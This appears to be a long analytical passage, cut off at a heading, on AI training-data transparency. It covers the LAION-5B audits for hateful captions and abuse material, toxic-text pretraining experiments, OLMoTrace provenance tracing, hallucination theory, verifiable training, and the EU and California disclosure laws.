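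LAION's safety scores were little help against hateful text because they were based on the images alone. About 6% of the captions on images marked unsafe were probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of the rest. But there were so many more unmarked images that they probably had most of the hateful captions. Some inoffensive images had captions about sexual violence against women.

Neither audit trained a model to test how the captions affected its output. Later researchers have used the open data to study that connection. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labels the people in the entire dataset so that others can compare the dataset's biases with those of models trained on it. The paper also cites evidence that larger datasets can amplify stereotypes, such as labeling Black and Latino men as criminals.

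### Abuse images in LAION-5B

By 2023, LAION-5B was rumored to include links to child sexual abuse material, but nobody had measured how many. Searching for such images is illegal, and anyone who comes across them may have to report them. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reports the first systematic check, carried out for the Stanford Internet Observatory.

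The researchers did not view the images. They sent links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that reduces an image to a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. They began with the links that LAION's own classifier had scored as most likely to be unsafe. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is legally allowed to examine such material, checked matches where it could.

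The team checked more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). It found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside organizations validated 1,008, as reported in 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. In an interview with Justin Hendrix, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023), Thiel said that about 30% of the links they checked were already dead. Developers who had downloaded the images earlier could have trained on material no longer online. Thiel guessed that the true total was two to five times what the team had found.

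The discovery did not establish why Stable Diffusion could generate abuse images. The confirmed images made up about one in 5.8 million entries. A model trained on adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children may be able to combine the two without having seen an abuse image. According to the Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, this is possible, but the abuse images likely still had some influence, especially where the same image appeared repeatedly. To measure that influence, someone would have to retrain the model without the abuse images.

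If a model's ability to generate sexual images of children comes mainly from combining legal material, deleting the illegal images from its training data will not remove that ability. Thiel therefore wanted more drastic changes to future training sets, such as excluding either explicit material or images of children. The illegal images must still be deleted, because every copy is a further wrong to the child it shows.

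### Cleaning the list

LAION (2023) withdrew its datasets on December 19, a day before the report's official publication date. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. Thiel said that an outside party had come to Stanford after failing to get anyone to act.

Deleting only the few thousand links to abuse images from the public file would have exposed them, because anyone could compare the old and new versions to see which links were missing. To prevent this, LAION (2024) also removed tens of millions of other links from the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B.

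LAION looked for links to illegal images by comparing its list with 16.2 million fingerprints from child-protection organizations in Britain and Canada, and with Stanford's findings. It removed 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008. One version of Re-LAION-5B also excludes about 65 million images with a safety score above 0.95 and suspicious keywords. A stricter version uses a cutoff of 0.45 to remove most of the pornography, about 176 million images.

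LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but the true total could be larger. The count includes only images that the organizations already knew about, and it leaves out edited copies because the fingerprints LAION used have to match exactly.

Outsiders can download Re-LAION-5B and repeat the audits of pornography and hateful captions. LAION describes no filter for hateful captions, so many may remain. Most people have to trust LAION and its partners that the abuse images are gone, because checking requires confidential lists of fingerprints.

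### Models trained on the old list

Correcting a dataset does not change the weights of a model already trained on it. Thiel told Hendrix that "the majority of the harm is really in the models" and estimated that people had built thousands of models on Stable Diffusion 1.5, many of them specialized in explicit images.

Stanford recommended that distributors stop offering models based on version 1.5 that lacked safety measures. Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in August 2024, eight months after the report. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes the company calling this a "planned deprecation". According to an article reposted by the AI Incident Database, the same model was still available on another site, Civitai, along with hundreds of derivatives. Even releasing a properly retrained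 replacement would not have removed the copies that people already had.

### The penalty for publishing data

Thiel pointed out that the audit was possible only because LAION had published its data, though he expected some readers to conclude that open models were the problem. Nobody outside OpenAI could audit DALL-E's training data in the same way.

Private collections can contain the same material. Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of suspected items in its AI training data in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). The company removed them before training but did not say where they came from. NCMEC, the American center that receives such reports, counted 1.1 million from Amazon's AI services that year and said they contained no actionable information. These counts cover suspected material, so they aren't comparable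 with Stanford's 1,008 externally confirmed items. Stanford could check LAION's data independently, but the public knows only what Amazon chose to report.

Publishing data also increases legal risk. Zingg and colleagues point out that anyone can search an open dataset for personal or copyrighted material, while it is much harder to prove that a secret one contains any. They report that legal uncertainty has already reduced the amount of open training data, and that some developers now publish most but not all of their data. Thiel noticed a similar change in Stable Diffusion. Newer versions were safer, but their developers disclosed less about the training.

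LAION was partly responsible for the penalty. It published the links, which led researchers around the world to download illegal images unknowingly, and this does not happen when a collection is kept private. Thiel believed that LAION could have excluded every known abuse image if it had consulted a child-safety organization while building the list.

The rest of the penalty is for being open, since an equally careless developer that keeps its data private is less likely to face the same consequences. Thiel proposed opening the training data of closed models to outside audit as well. Laws requiring developers to describe their training data could also narrow the difference, if they apply to closed developers. LAION has continued to release open data, and its *News & releases* page lists a newer dataset with 13 million hours of video.

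### Can toxic text make a model easier to correct?

The case for deleting hateful but legal text depends mostly on how the text affects the model. Developers commonly filter it out. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing explicit and harmful content before training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether it might be better to leave some in.

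Their reasoning starts from the fact that a model has to represent more concepts than it has separate directions for in its activations, so the directions overlap. They define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E = max |v · vⱼ|

Here v is the concept's direction and vⱼ is another concept's direction, both of length 1. Suppose toxicity overlaps with informal speech by 0.8. Steering the activations 10 units away from toxicity then also moves them 8 units away from informal speech. With an overlap of 0.1, the side effect is only 1 unit. In a tiny artificial model, the entanglement of a rare pattern fell sharply as the researchers added more examples of it. They expected toxicity to behave the same way.

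To test this on a language model, they trained versions of the fully open OLMo-1B, which has about a billion weights. The clean text came from C4, the web collection whose list of banned words Bender and colleagues had criticized. The toxic text came from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text constant and varied the toxic share of the mixture from 0% to 25%.

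The researchers then trained probes on different parts of each model to recognize toxic text. The probes were about 1 percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% toxic text than in the one trained with none. This gain is small, but the model trained with toxic text also had more parts where the probes were very accurate, and steering uses only the best 30 parts. Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the artificial model, so its role in OLMo is an inference.

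The table shows how toxic the models' output was on two sets of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how badly they predicted ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column.

| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
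| 10% toxic | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

The toxic text made the model worse without steering, but with weak steering the model produced much less toxic output than the clean one, at almost the same prediction error. The benefit peaked at 10% toxic text.

Strong steering gave the lowest toxicity but worsened the model's predictions, so comparing settings with similar prediction errors is fairer. Medium steering of the 10% model and strong steering of the clean model had errors of 2.85 and 2.88. At these settings, the 10% model did far better on ToxiGen, which concerns minority groups, but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts.

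The approach also worked with DPO, a form of training on preferred answers. After DPO, the 10% model scored 27.45 on ToxiGen and 13.02 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the clean model scored 38.86 and 29.67. This may be the more useful result, since developers already commonly use this kind of training.

These models are very small and were trained on at most 26 billion tokens. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount of toxic text by experiment instead of copying the 10%. Ordinary web pages may already contain enough abuse for a large model trained on them to represent it well. The scores come from Perspective, so they may share the bias that Bender and colleagues pointed out.

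### Newer evidence on filtering

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (January 2026) reports an experiment on a small training collection in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting them significantly reduced the model's bias and slightly reduced its performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences reduced performance about as much but did not reduce bias as much. The toxic sentences therefore contributed to the bias, a causal link that counting LAION's captions could not establish.

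This is consistent with Li and colleagues, who also found that toxic text made the uncorrected model worse. The BabyLM experiment measured bias during pretraining, so it doesn't show whether later training would have corrected one model more easily than the other.

In the same experiment, a larger model rewrote toxic sentences while keeping their meaning, but bias fell surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriter introduced its own biases. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) proposes a more controlled method that makes toxic words less likely during rewriting.

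Filters also make mistakes. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared developers' methods for removing harmful text and found that rules and classifiers removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Filters designed to select high-quality text did not necessarily remove the harmful material. Most developers keep their filters secret, so outsiders can seldom check for these mistakes.

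Relying on later training is also risky, because it can leave much of the toxic output in place. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) gave toxic prompts to Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that made it an assistant. Their measure of toxic output fell from 99% to 63%.

The best choice may depend on who controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the steering on, but anyone who downloads the weights can turn it off. If the developer had followed Li and colleagues' method, that person would then have the more toxic model. Filtering toxic text before training is therefore easier to justify for open-weight models.

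## Fully open models: tracing OLMo's answers to its training data

The audits of LAION-5B showed what outsiders can find in published training data, but nobody could use them to link a particular image to a particular output. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, makes the fully open OLMo models and has built a tool that looks for such links in text.

### Levels of openness

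Zingg and colleagues classified models, as of October 2026, by whether their developers publish the weights, the training data, and the training code and documentation.

| Weights | Training data | Training code | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | Closed | GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok |
| Open | Closed | Closed | Llama 4, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4, Gemma 4, Mistral Large 3 |
| Open | Open | Closed | Zamba2 |
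| Open | Closed | Open | ALIA (Spain) |
| Open | Open | Open | OLMo, Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland), Marin, SmolLM3, Nemotron 3 |

Even the models in the last row can have gaps in their published data. Nvidia has no right to redistribute some of the data for Nemotron 3, and a small fraction of SmolLM3's data is not public.

Fully open models are also trained on text that other models generated. Nvidia's later training data for mathematics and coding consists largely of such text. Apertus was trained on model-generated answers that a language model had helped to grade. A model can pick up traits from the model that generated its training text, so a bias in a fully open model may come from a closed model, whose training data outsiders cannot search.

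### How OLMoTrace works

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool on Ai2's public chat site. After OLMo answers a question, the user can click a button to see which parts of the answer occur word for word in the model's training data, and in which documents. For OLMo 2 32B, the tool takes about 4.5 seconds to search 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) from every stage of training.

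The speed comes from an index that Ai2 prepares in advance. It lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow, like a dictionary with an entry for each place where a phrase could begin. The software finds a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps. The tool then works as follows:

1. From each starting point in the answer, it finds the longest sequence of words that also occurs in the training data. A sequence may not run past the end of a sentence, and the tool drops any that lies inside a longer one.
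2. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each sequence and keeps the sequences with the lowest products. It keeps one for every 20 tokens in the answer, so an answer of 458 tokens, the average in one test, yields 23.
3. For each sequence, it fetches up to ten passages from the training data that contain it.
4. It merges sequences that overlap and passages that come from the same document.
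5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that favors documents sharing distinctive words with the question and answer.

The second step favors rare words over long sequences. It ranks three tokens that each make up one in 10,000 of the training text above six that each make up one in 50, because the product of their frequencies is lower (10⁻¹² versus 6.4 × 10⁻¹¹). When Liu and colleagues ranked sequences by length instead, the documents were less relevant.

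Many matches are still uninformative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of an answer about Celine Dion, where the matching sequences include "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" and "performing at a young age and gained". The first clearly comes from text about her, but the second could come from any singer's biography. In a test on 98 conversations, GPT-4o judged the top-ranked document relevant 63% of the time.

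### A false date and its likely source

*Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) reports that OLMo 2 13B gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace helped explain this hallucination by finding the false date in examples from the model's later training. Ai2 then removed text containing such dates from the later training data for the 32B model.

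Liu writes only that the model "may have learned" the date from these examples, and gives no figures on how often either model states a false date. Anyone can compare the two models' answers, but the models differ in size as well as training data. A better test would be to repeat the 13B model's later training without the examples. Outsiders could do this more easily than most retraining experiments, because the later stage is small. For the 32B model, that stage used 1.6 billion tokens, about one three-thousandth of the total. However, removing the false date would not teach the model the correct one.

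OLMo's own developers found this fault. In VentureBeat's *What's inside the LLM?*, Liu says that Ai2 learned from the tool that some of its later training data "was not good". A closed company could build a similar index for private use, but open data lets outsiders repeat the search and dispute the explanation.

Even a correctly stated cutoff date can mislead users. Ai2 describes a study in which models often relied on documents much older than their claimed cutoff suggested, so a doctor who trusts that date might get outdated advice.

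### Why a match does not prove the cause

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the training documents traced from an answer as causes of that answer or as evidence that it is true.

Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found that it calculates the answer, with one part of the model estimating the total and another working out the last digit. GeekWire reports that Ai2 found the same sum word for word in OLMo's training data. OLMo may therefore have memorized the answer, but it may also calculate it as Claude does. Because the data is open, a researcher could find sums that never appear in it and test OLMo on those. If OLMo did as well on them as on sums that do appear, memorization would be a poor explanation.

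The tool also misses sources that express the same thing in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that many documents share. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source first far less often than a competing method did.

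Some of what a model learns may not be in the published data, because in some kinds of later training the model learns from answers it writes itself. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) tracked false answers that models, including an Olmo 3 model, produced in this way. Memorization scores for these answers generally rose after a model had produced them. In a Qwen3 model, the scores also rose for answers it had not yet produced, so part of the increase in that model must have another cause. A search of the published datasets would miss answers the model wrote during training unless the developer had saved and released them.

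### Estimating a document's influence

Influence methods ask how much a document changed the model. Training on a document moves the weights in some direction, g. A small change to the weights in another direction, a, would make the answer more probable. The simplest estimate of the document's influence on the answer is

influence ≈ s (a · g)

where s is the size of the training step. The score is positive if the document pushed the weights toward the answer and negative if it pushed them away. Because the method doesn't compare words, it can detect the influence of a paraphrase.

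However, each direction has as many numbers as the model has weights. For OLMo 2 32B, scoring every document for one answer would mean calculating

3.2 billion documents × 32 billion weights ≈ 10²⁰ numbers

which takes about as much work as training on the whole collection once. More accurate versions also account for how the weights interact. Liu and colleagues consider these methods intractable for trillions of tokens. A researcher could use OLMoTrace to choose a few hundred documents and estimate the influence of only those, but this would again leave out most paraphrases.

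*TRAK* (2023) tested an estimate that takes less computation on a much smaller problem. The researchers trained an existing model further on a set of abstracts, then selected facts that it answered correctly only after this training. They checked whether their method could find the abstracts that stated each fact. This is a fairer test than searching a vast collection for a plausible source, because the abstracts were known to have taught the model something.

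### Facts that appear only once

Many false answers have no source in the training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, though the birthday is in the autumn. They also show mathematically that pretraining leads to such errors even if every statement in the training data is true.

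The result concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help with the next one. Suppose the training text states a birthday 1,000 times. Of these statements, 800 concern 20 famous people, with 40 statements each. The other 200 concern 200 people whose birthdays appear only once. The singleton rate, the share of statements whose subject appears just once, is

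r = 200 / 1,000 = 20%

If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that it concerns one of the 200 and that the remaining text doesn't give that person's birthday. For the same reason, about 20% of new birthday statements will concern people whose birthdays the training text never gave. A model that guesses these birthdays will be wrong 364 times out of 365. So if 20% of birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

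This percentage is a share of statements, not people. In the example, 200 of the 220 people, or 91%, appear only once. The 20% error rate applies when people come up as often as they do in the training text, where Einstein appears far more often than an obscure relative in an obituary.

The exact theorem gives a somewhat lower figure. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ r − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

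E is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for birthdays, and N is the number of statements. With r = 20%, 100 million statements and δ = 0, the minimum error rate is

0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18

With a million statements it is only about 8%, and with the 1,000 in the example the formula gives no useful minimum.

The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes a model toward good calibration, so δ is usually small. A program that answered questions from a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but its δ would be large. Hallucination is therefore not inevitable in a finished assistant, because later training can teach it to decline to answer.

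### What open data lets outsiders calculate

With open training data, outsiders can estimate r for birthdays, court cases or any other kind of arbitrary fact, and predict where the pretrained model will make the most errors.

Counting is still difficult because the theorem assumes that each fact has only one wording. "Born on March 30, 1968" and "born 30 March 1968" state the same fact, but an exact search would count them separately, once each. The counts would overestimate r unless someone first grouped the wordings.

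Word counts are easier to obtain and also useful. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) counted how often word sequences appeared in models' pretraining data. When models answered from memory, they hallucinated less on average if the question was made of more common sequences. When they had to take the answer from a supplied text, the frequency of the answer itself strongly indicated whether it was true.

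Removing facts that appear only once in the training data can reduce a model's ability to make discoveries. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA, varying the share of facts that appeared once. Models trained on a larger share of these facts consistently made more correct proposals that were absent from the training data. To make a discovery, a model has to go beyond its training data, and what it then produces may be false. If half of its plausible new statements are true, it will produce, on average, one hallucination for every discovery. This trade-off may be acceptable in a laboratory that tests every proposal, but not in a chatbot that answers questions about people's lives.

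### Tests that reward guessing

Facts seen only once in training help explain why pretrained models make false statements, but not why assistants keep making them after later training. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers compete on. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model that guesses 365 unknown birthdays will score about one point and make about 364 false statements, while a model that answers "I don't know" each time will score zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth could give partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below a decent answer containing a hallucination.

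They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then expect to lose a point by answering:

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1

With 95% confidence, the model would expect to gain half a point by answering. Answering raises its expected score only if its confidence is above the threshold. *Nature* published a later version of the paper under a new title that describes the problem with the tests, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

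Nobody could discover this cause by inspecting a model. Its activations might show that it is guessing, but not that its developer wanted to do well on a leaderboard that doesn't penalize wrong answers. The training code of a fully open model can at least show whether the developer rewarded the model for declining to answer. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and their explanation slightly understates the responsibility of developers, who can reward their own models for admitting uncertainty whatever the public tests measure.

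### Do the published weights come from the published data?

This tracing assumes that the developer trained the model on the data it published. As Zingg and colleagues point out, outsiders cannot confirm this for current large models, because retraining is expensive and does not give exactly the same weights.

The weights differ partly because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers matters. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums into thousands of parts and combines them in an order that depends on the hardware. Over a long training run, the rounding differences add up, so an honest developer and a dishonest one could both fail an exact comparison.

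Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) show in *OPEN-1B* that a developer can avoid the problem. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion weights using software that performs every calculation in the same order on any supported machine. The company published the data, the weights after every 100 steps and a digital fingerprint for each step. Anyone can repeat a single step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches exactly. No volunteer could repeat all 80,957 steps, so Gensyn wants many people to check a few each.

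How much this proves depends on how many steps they check. Suppose a developer had secretly used other data in 1% of the steps. Checking 300 steps at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the developer had changed only one step, the chance of detecting it would be less than 0.4%. Random checks are therefore much more likely to find a large undisclosed source of biased text than to find a few hidden documents.

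OPEN-1B's training was exactly repeatable, which made it about five times as expensive as training with ordinary software. Because of the cost, OPEN-1B was trained on a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, and it scores lower on standard tests. Donaghy and colleagues go too far when they claim that an auditor can be certain which biases the model may have, because an auditor can know a model's exact training data without knowing what the model learned from it.

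Other methods require outsiders to do more work or to trust someone else. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the developer keeps a log of how its machines rounded numbers, and an auditor uses the log to repeat the training exactly, which means paying for a second training run. In attested training, a secure chip signs a record of the code, the data and the resulting weights, so users have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer. Attested training has so far worked only for small models and short additional training.

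### Partial checks still constrain developers

Outsiders can still catch some kinds of dishonesty without a full proof. According to Zingg and colleagues, users of a fully open model can confirm that they have the same files as everyone else, read the training code, search the data, and retrain part of the model to see if the result is approximately right. To deceive them, a developer would have to make the published data, code and weights look consistent under all of these checks. Searching the data also shows how much it overlaps with test questions, an overlap that no company in the Foundation Model Transparency Index adequately disclosed. With a closed model, users can only test its behavior, and the company could replace the model without telling them.

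Zingg and colleagues doubt that partial checks do much to deter dishonest developers if the chance of detection is low. They add that a government might examine a model's data and approve the model without knowing whether the developer had trained it on that data. These doubts matter less for ordinary bias, since a developer who has overlooked it has no reason to publish false data.

### Why released models are hard to repair

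Ai2's fix for OLMo's false date applied only to the 32B model's training data, so it did not reach the 13B models that people had already downloaded. Programmers can usually repair ordinary software by changing a few lines and deliver the new version through an automatic update. Zingg and colleagues point out that language models have neither advantage. Further training may only hide a fault, so the one sure repair is to retrain from scratch, which costs too much to do every time a fault is found. Users who run a model offline may never hear of a new version, and those who have adapted it may find that an update no longer works with their changes.

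A partial repair for hallucination can still be useful, as Goodfire's was in Gemma, whereas in security one remaining weakness may be enough for an attacker. Users who know the right answer can also apply quick methods for correcting single facts in a model's weights.

Whether people switch to a corrected version of a model depends partly on who is harmed by its faults. Someone who uses a model to answer their own questions benefits from a version that makes fewer false statements. An employer who uses a biased model to screen applicants has less reason to replace it, because the bias harms the applicants, who usually cannot choose the model or even identify it.

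## Laws that require training-data summaries: the EU and California

Developers of fully open models publish their training data by choice. Two laws now require other companies to publish at least a summary of theirs. The EU's AI Act has required these summaries since August 2, 2025, for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, and California's AB 2013 has required them since January 1, 2026. Officials in both places expected the summaries to help people deal with biased output, among other problems. So far, the leading companies' summaries have been too vague to explain a model's answers.

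### What the EU asks for

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content a developer used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form for this summary. Developers, including those of open-weight models, must fill it in and cover every stage of training.

| Kind of data | What the developer must publish |
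|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, with a link, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from copyright holders | Whether it used any, and whether this was text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | The names of those already publicly known, and a general description of the rest |
| Crawled websites | The crawler's name and behavior, the dates, the types of content and a list of the main sites |
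| User data | Whether it used any, and from which products |
| Synthetic data | The names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market, and information about any others |

The question about websites is the most demanding. A developer must list the top 10% of the domain names it crawled, ranked by how much content came from each. A developer that took text from 2 million sites would list 200,000 names. Small companies may list fewer. However, developers do not have to state how much came from each site, and the list leaves out sites whose content they obtained through a public collection such as Common Crawl. Two weeks after the form came out, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that it was unclear whether companies should rank text, images and video separately or together.

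Other answers can be very broad. For text, the form offers three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The 4.6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 2 32B and the 26 billion used for the small models trained partly on 4chan posts would both fall in the middle range. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for choosing these ranges over the precise figures the group had proposed.

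The form does not require the exact mixture of sources either, because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets. This conflicts with its hope that companies building products on a model could use the summary to judge how diverse the data is and guard against discrimination. They can judge little about diversity from a list of languages without proportions.

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty on August 2, 2026, a year after the duty began. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. A violation can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's page for the form still lists only the July 2025 version. The amendments to the AI Act known as the AI Omnibus changed other rules, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. They banned systems that generate child sexual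 abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent, and delayed the requirements for high-risk systems.

### How companies responded

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four from smaller developers and a similar but unlabeled document from Microsoft. Under a question about whether the company had trained the model on public data, the document stated only that Microsoft "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

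Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) July 30, three days before the AI Office gained its powers. By August 7 the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had found 39 summaries, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab later counted 80 in its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. On August 24 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

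The tracker also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but whose summaries the lab could not find. They include GPT-5.6 Sol and several models by IBM and Writer, two of the top three companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The lab calls this list preliminary. Some of the summaries may exist, since companies often put them on obscure pages.

The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, using a checklist of 242 items. Small developers of open models, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, get the highest grades, while the leading companies mostly get a C or C+ for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness. A high grade means the developer filled in the form well, but outsiders may still not learn much from it. Bria AI got an A for usefulness in the first round, although it trains only on licensed data and the form has almost no questions about such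 data.

### Testing two summaries

The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

| Question | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Languages | "Strong English coverage" and many others, not named | Seven examples, from English to Breton, without proportions |
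| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, and unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Main websites crawled | Types of site, such as government resources | Types of site, and endings such as .com and .org |
| Models that generated synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others | No names |
| Removal of illegal content | Four kinds of filter that OpenAI "may" use | "Active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" |

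If a researcher found that one of these models suggests Western dishes to people who write in Arabic, they would want to know how much Arabic text the model was trained on and where it came from. Naous and colleagues got much more Western results from Arabic Wikipedia than from local news, so the source matters. Neither summary mentions Arabic. A proper list of websites would help a little by showing whether the crawler had visited many Arab news sites, but the AI Accountability Lab reported in August that no developer had named the specific sites it crawled.

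The summaries are no better for explaining a toxic association, such as one between an ethnic group and crime. Anyone can search Common Crawl, but it is updated periodically and neither company gives the version it used. Even with the right version, a researcher could not tell which pages the companies' filters had removed. On the form, developers must explain how they treat illegal content, but not hateful text that is legal. Some give little detail even about illegal content. The lab found that xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material, months after the scandal over Grok's sexualized images.

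A false fact may come from a handful of documents among billions, too many for any summary to list. The OpenAI summary gives August 6, 2026, as the latest date of data collection, so if Astra gave a much earlier date, as OLMo did, a user could at least tell that it was wrong, but the summary would not show where the error came from.

The names of the models that generated synthetic data are more useful. If Astra makes a false statement, a researcher can ask GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 the same question through the API, as long as OpenAI still offers them. If they make the same mistake, Astra may have learned it from text they generated, though all four models may also have been trained on the same faulty web page. Astra's system card, which OpenAI wrote voluntarily, is even vaguer about the training data, so the law has produced some new information.

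### California's law and the xAI lawsuit

Concerns about hallucination and bias were among the reasons for California's law. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a judiciary committee saw data transparency as a way to reduce bias and address hallucination. A federation of labor unions supported the bill partly because employers might use AI to evaluate and hire workers. Industry groups objected that the bill was vague and threatened trade secrets. Lawmakers then changed the requirement from "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" and allowed developers to give the number of data points as a general range.

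The final law applies to developers of generative AI that Californians can use. They must post a training-data summary covering twelve topics on their websites, according to the court ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). These include the sources of the data, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned it, and whether any of it is synthetic. Unlike the EU, California provides no form and puts no particular agency in charge. Shen and colleagues expect the state to rely on its general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

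OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all posted documents. Google's is a brief statement that covers all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Anthropic's is the most detailed, but Shen and colleagues conclude that none is specific enough to change how companies train their models.

xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. Its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company argues that the law takes its property without compensation, forces it to speak, and is too vague. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, as PPC Land (2026) reports, and xAI appealed.

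California answered in July that the law covers only commercial speech, which American courts let states regulate more freely. According to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), the state argued that the disclosures help consumers choose between models. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, wrote in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that it expected the appeals court to rule later in 2026. xAI has already published a summary for Grok 4.5 under the EU's rules, disclosing some of the kinds of information it wants to withhold in California.

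### Why companies withhold details

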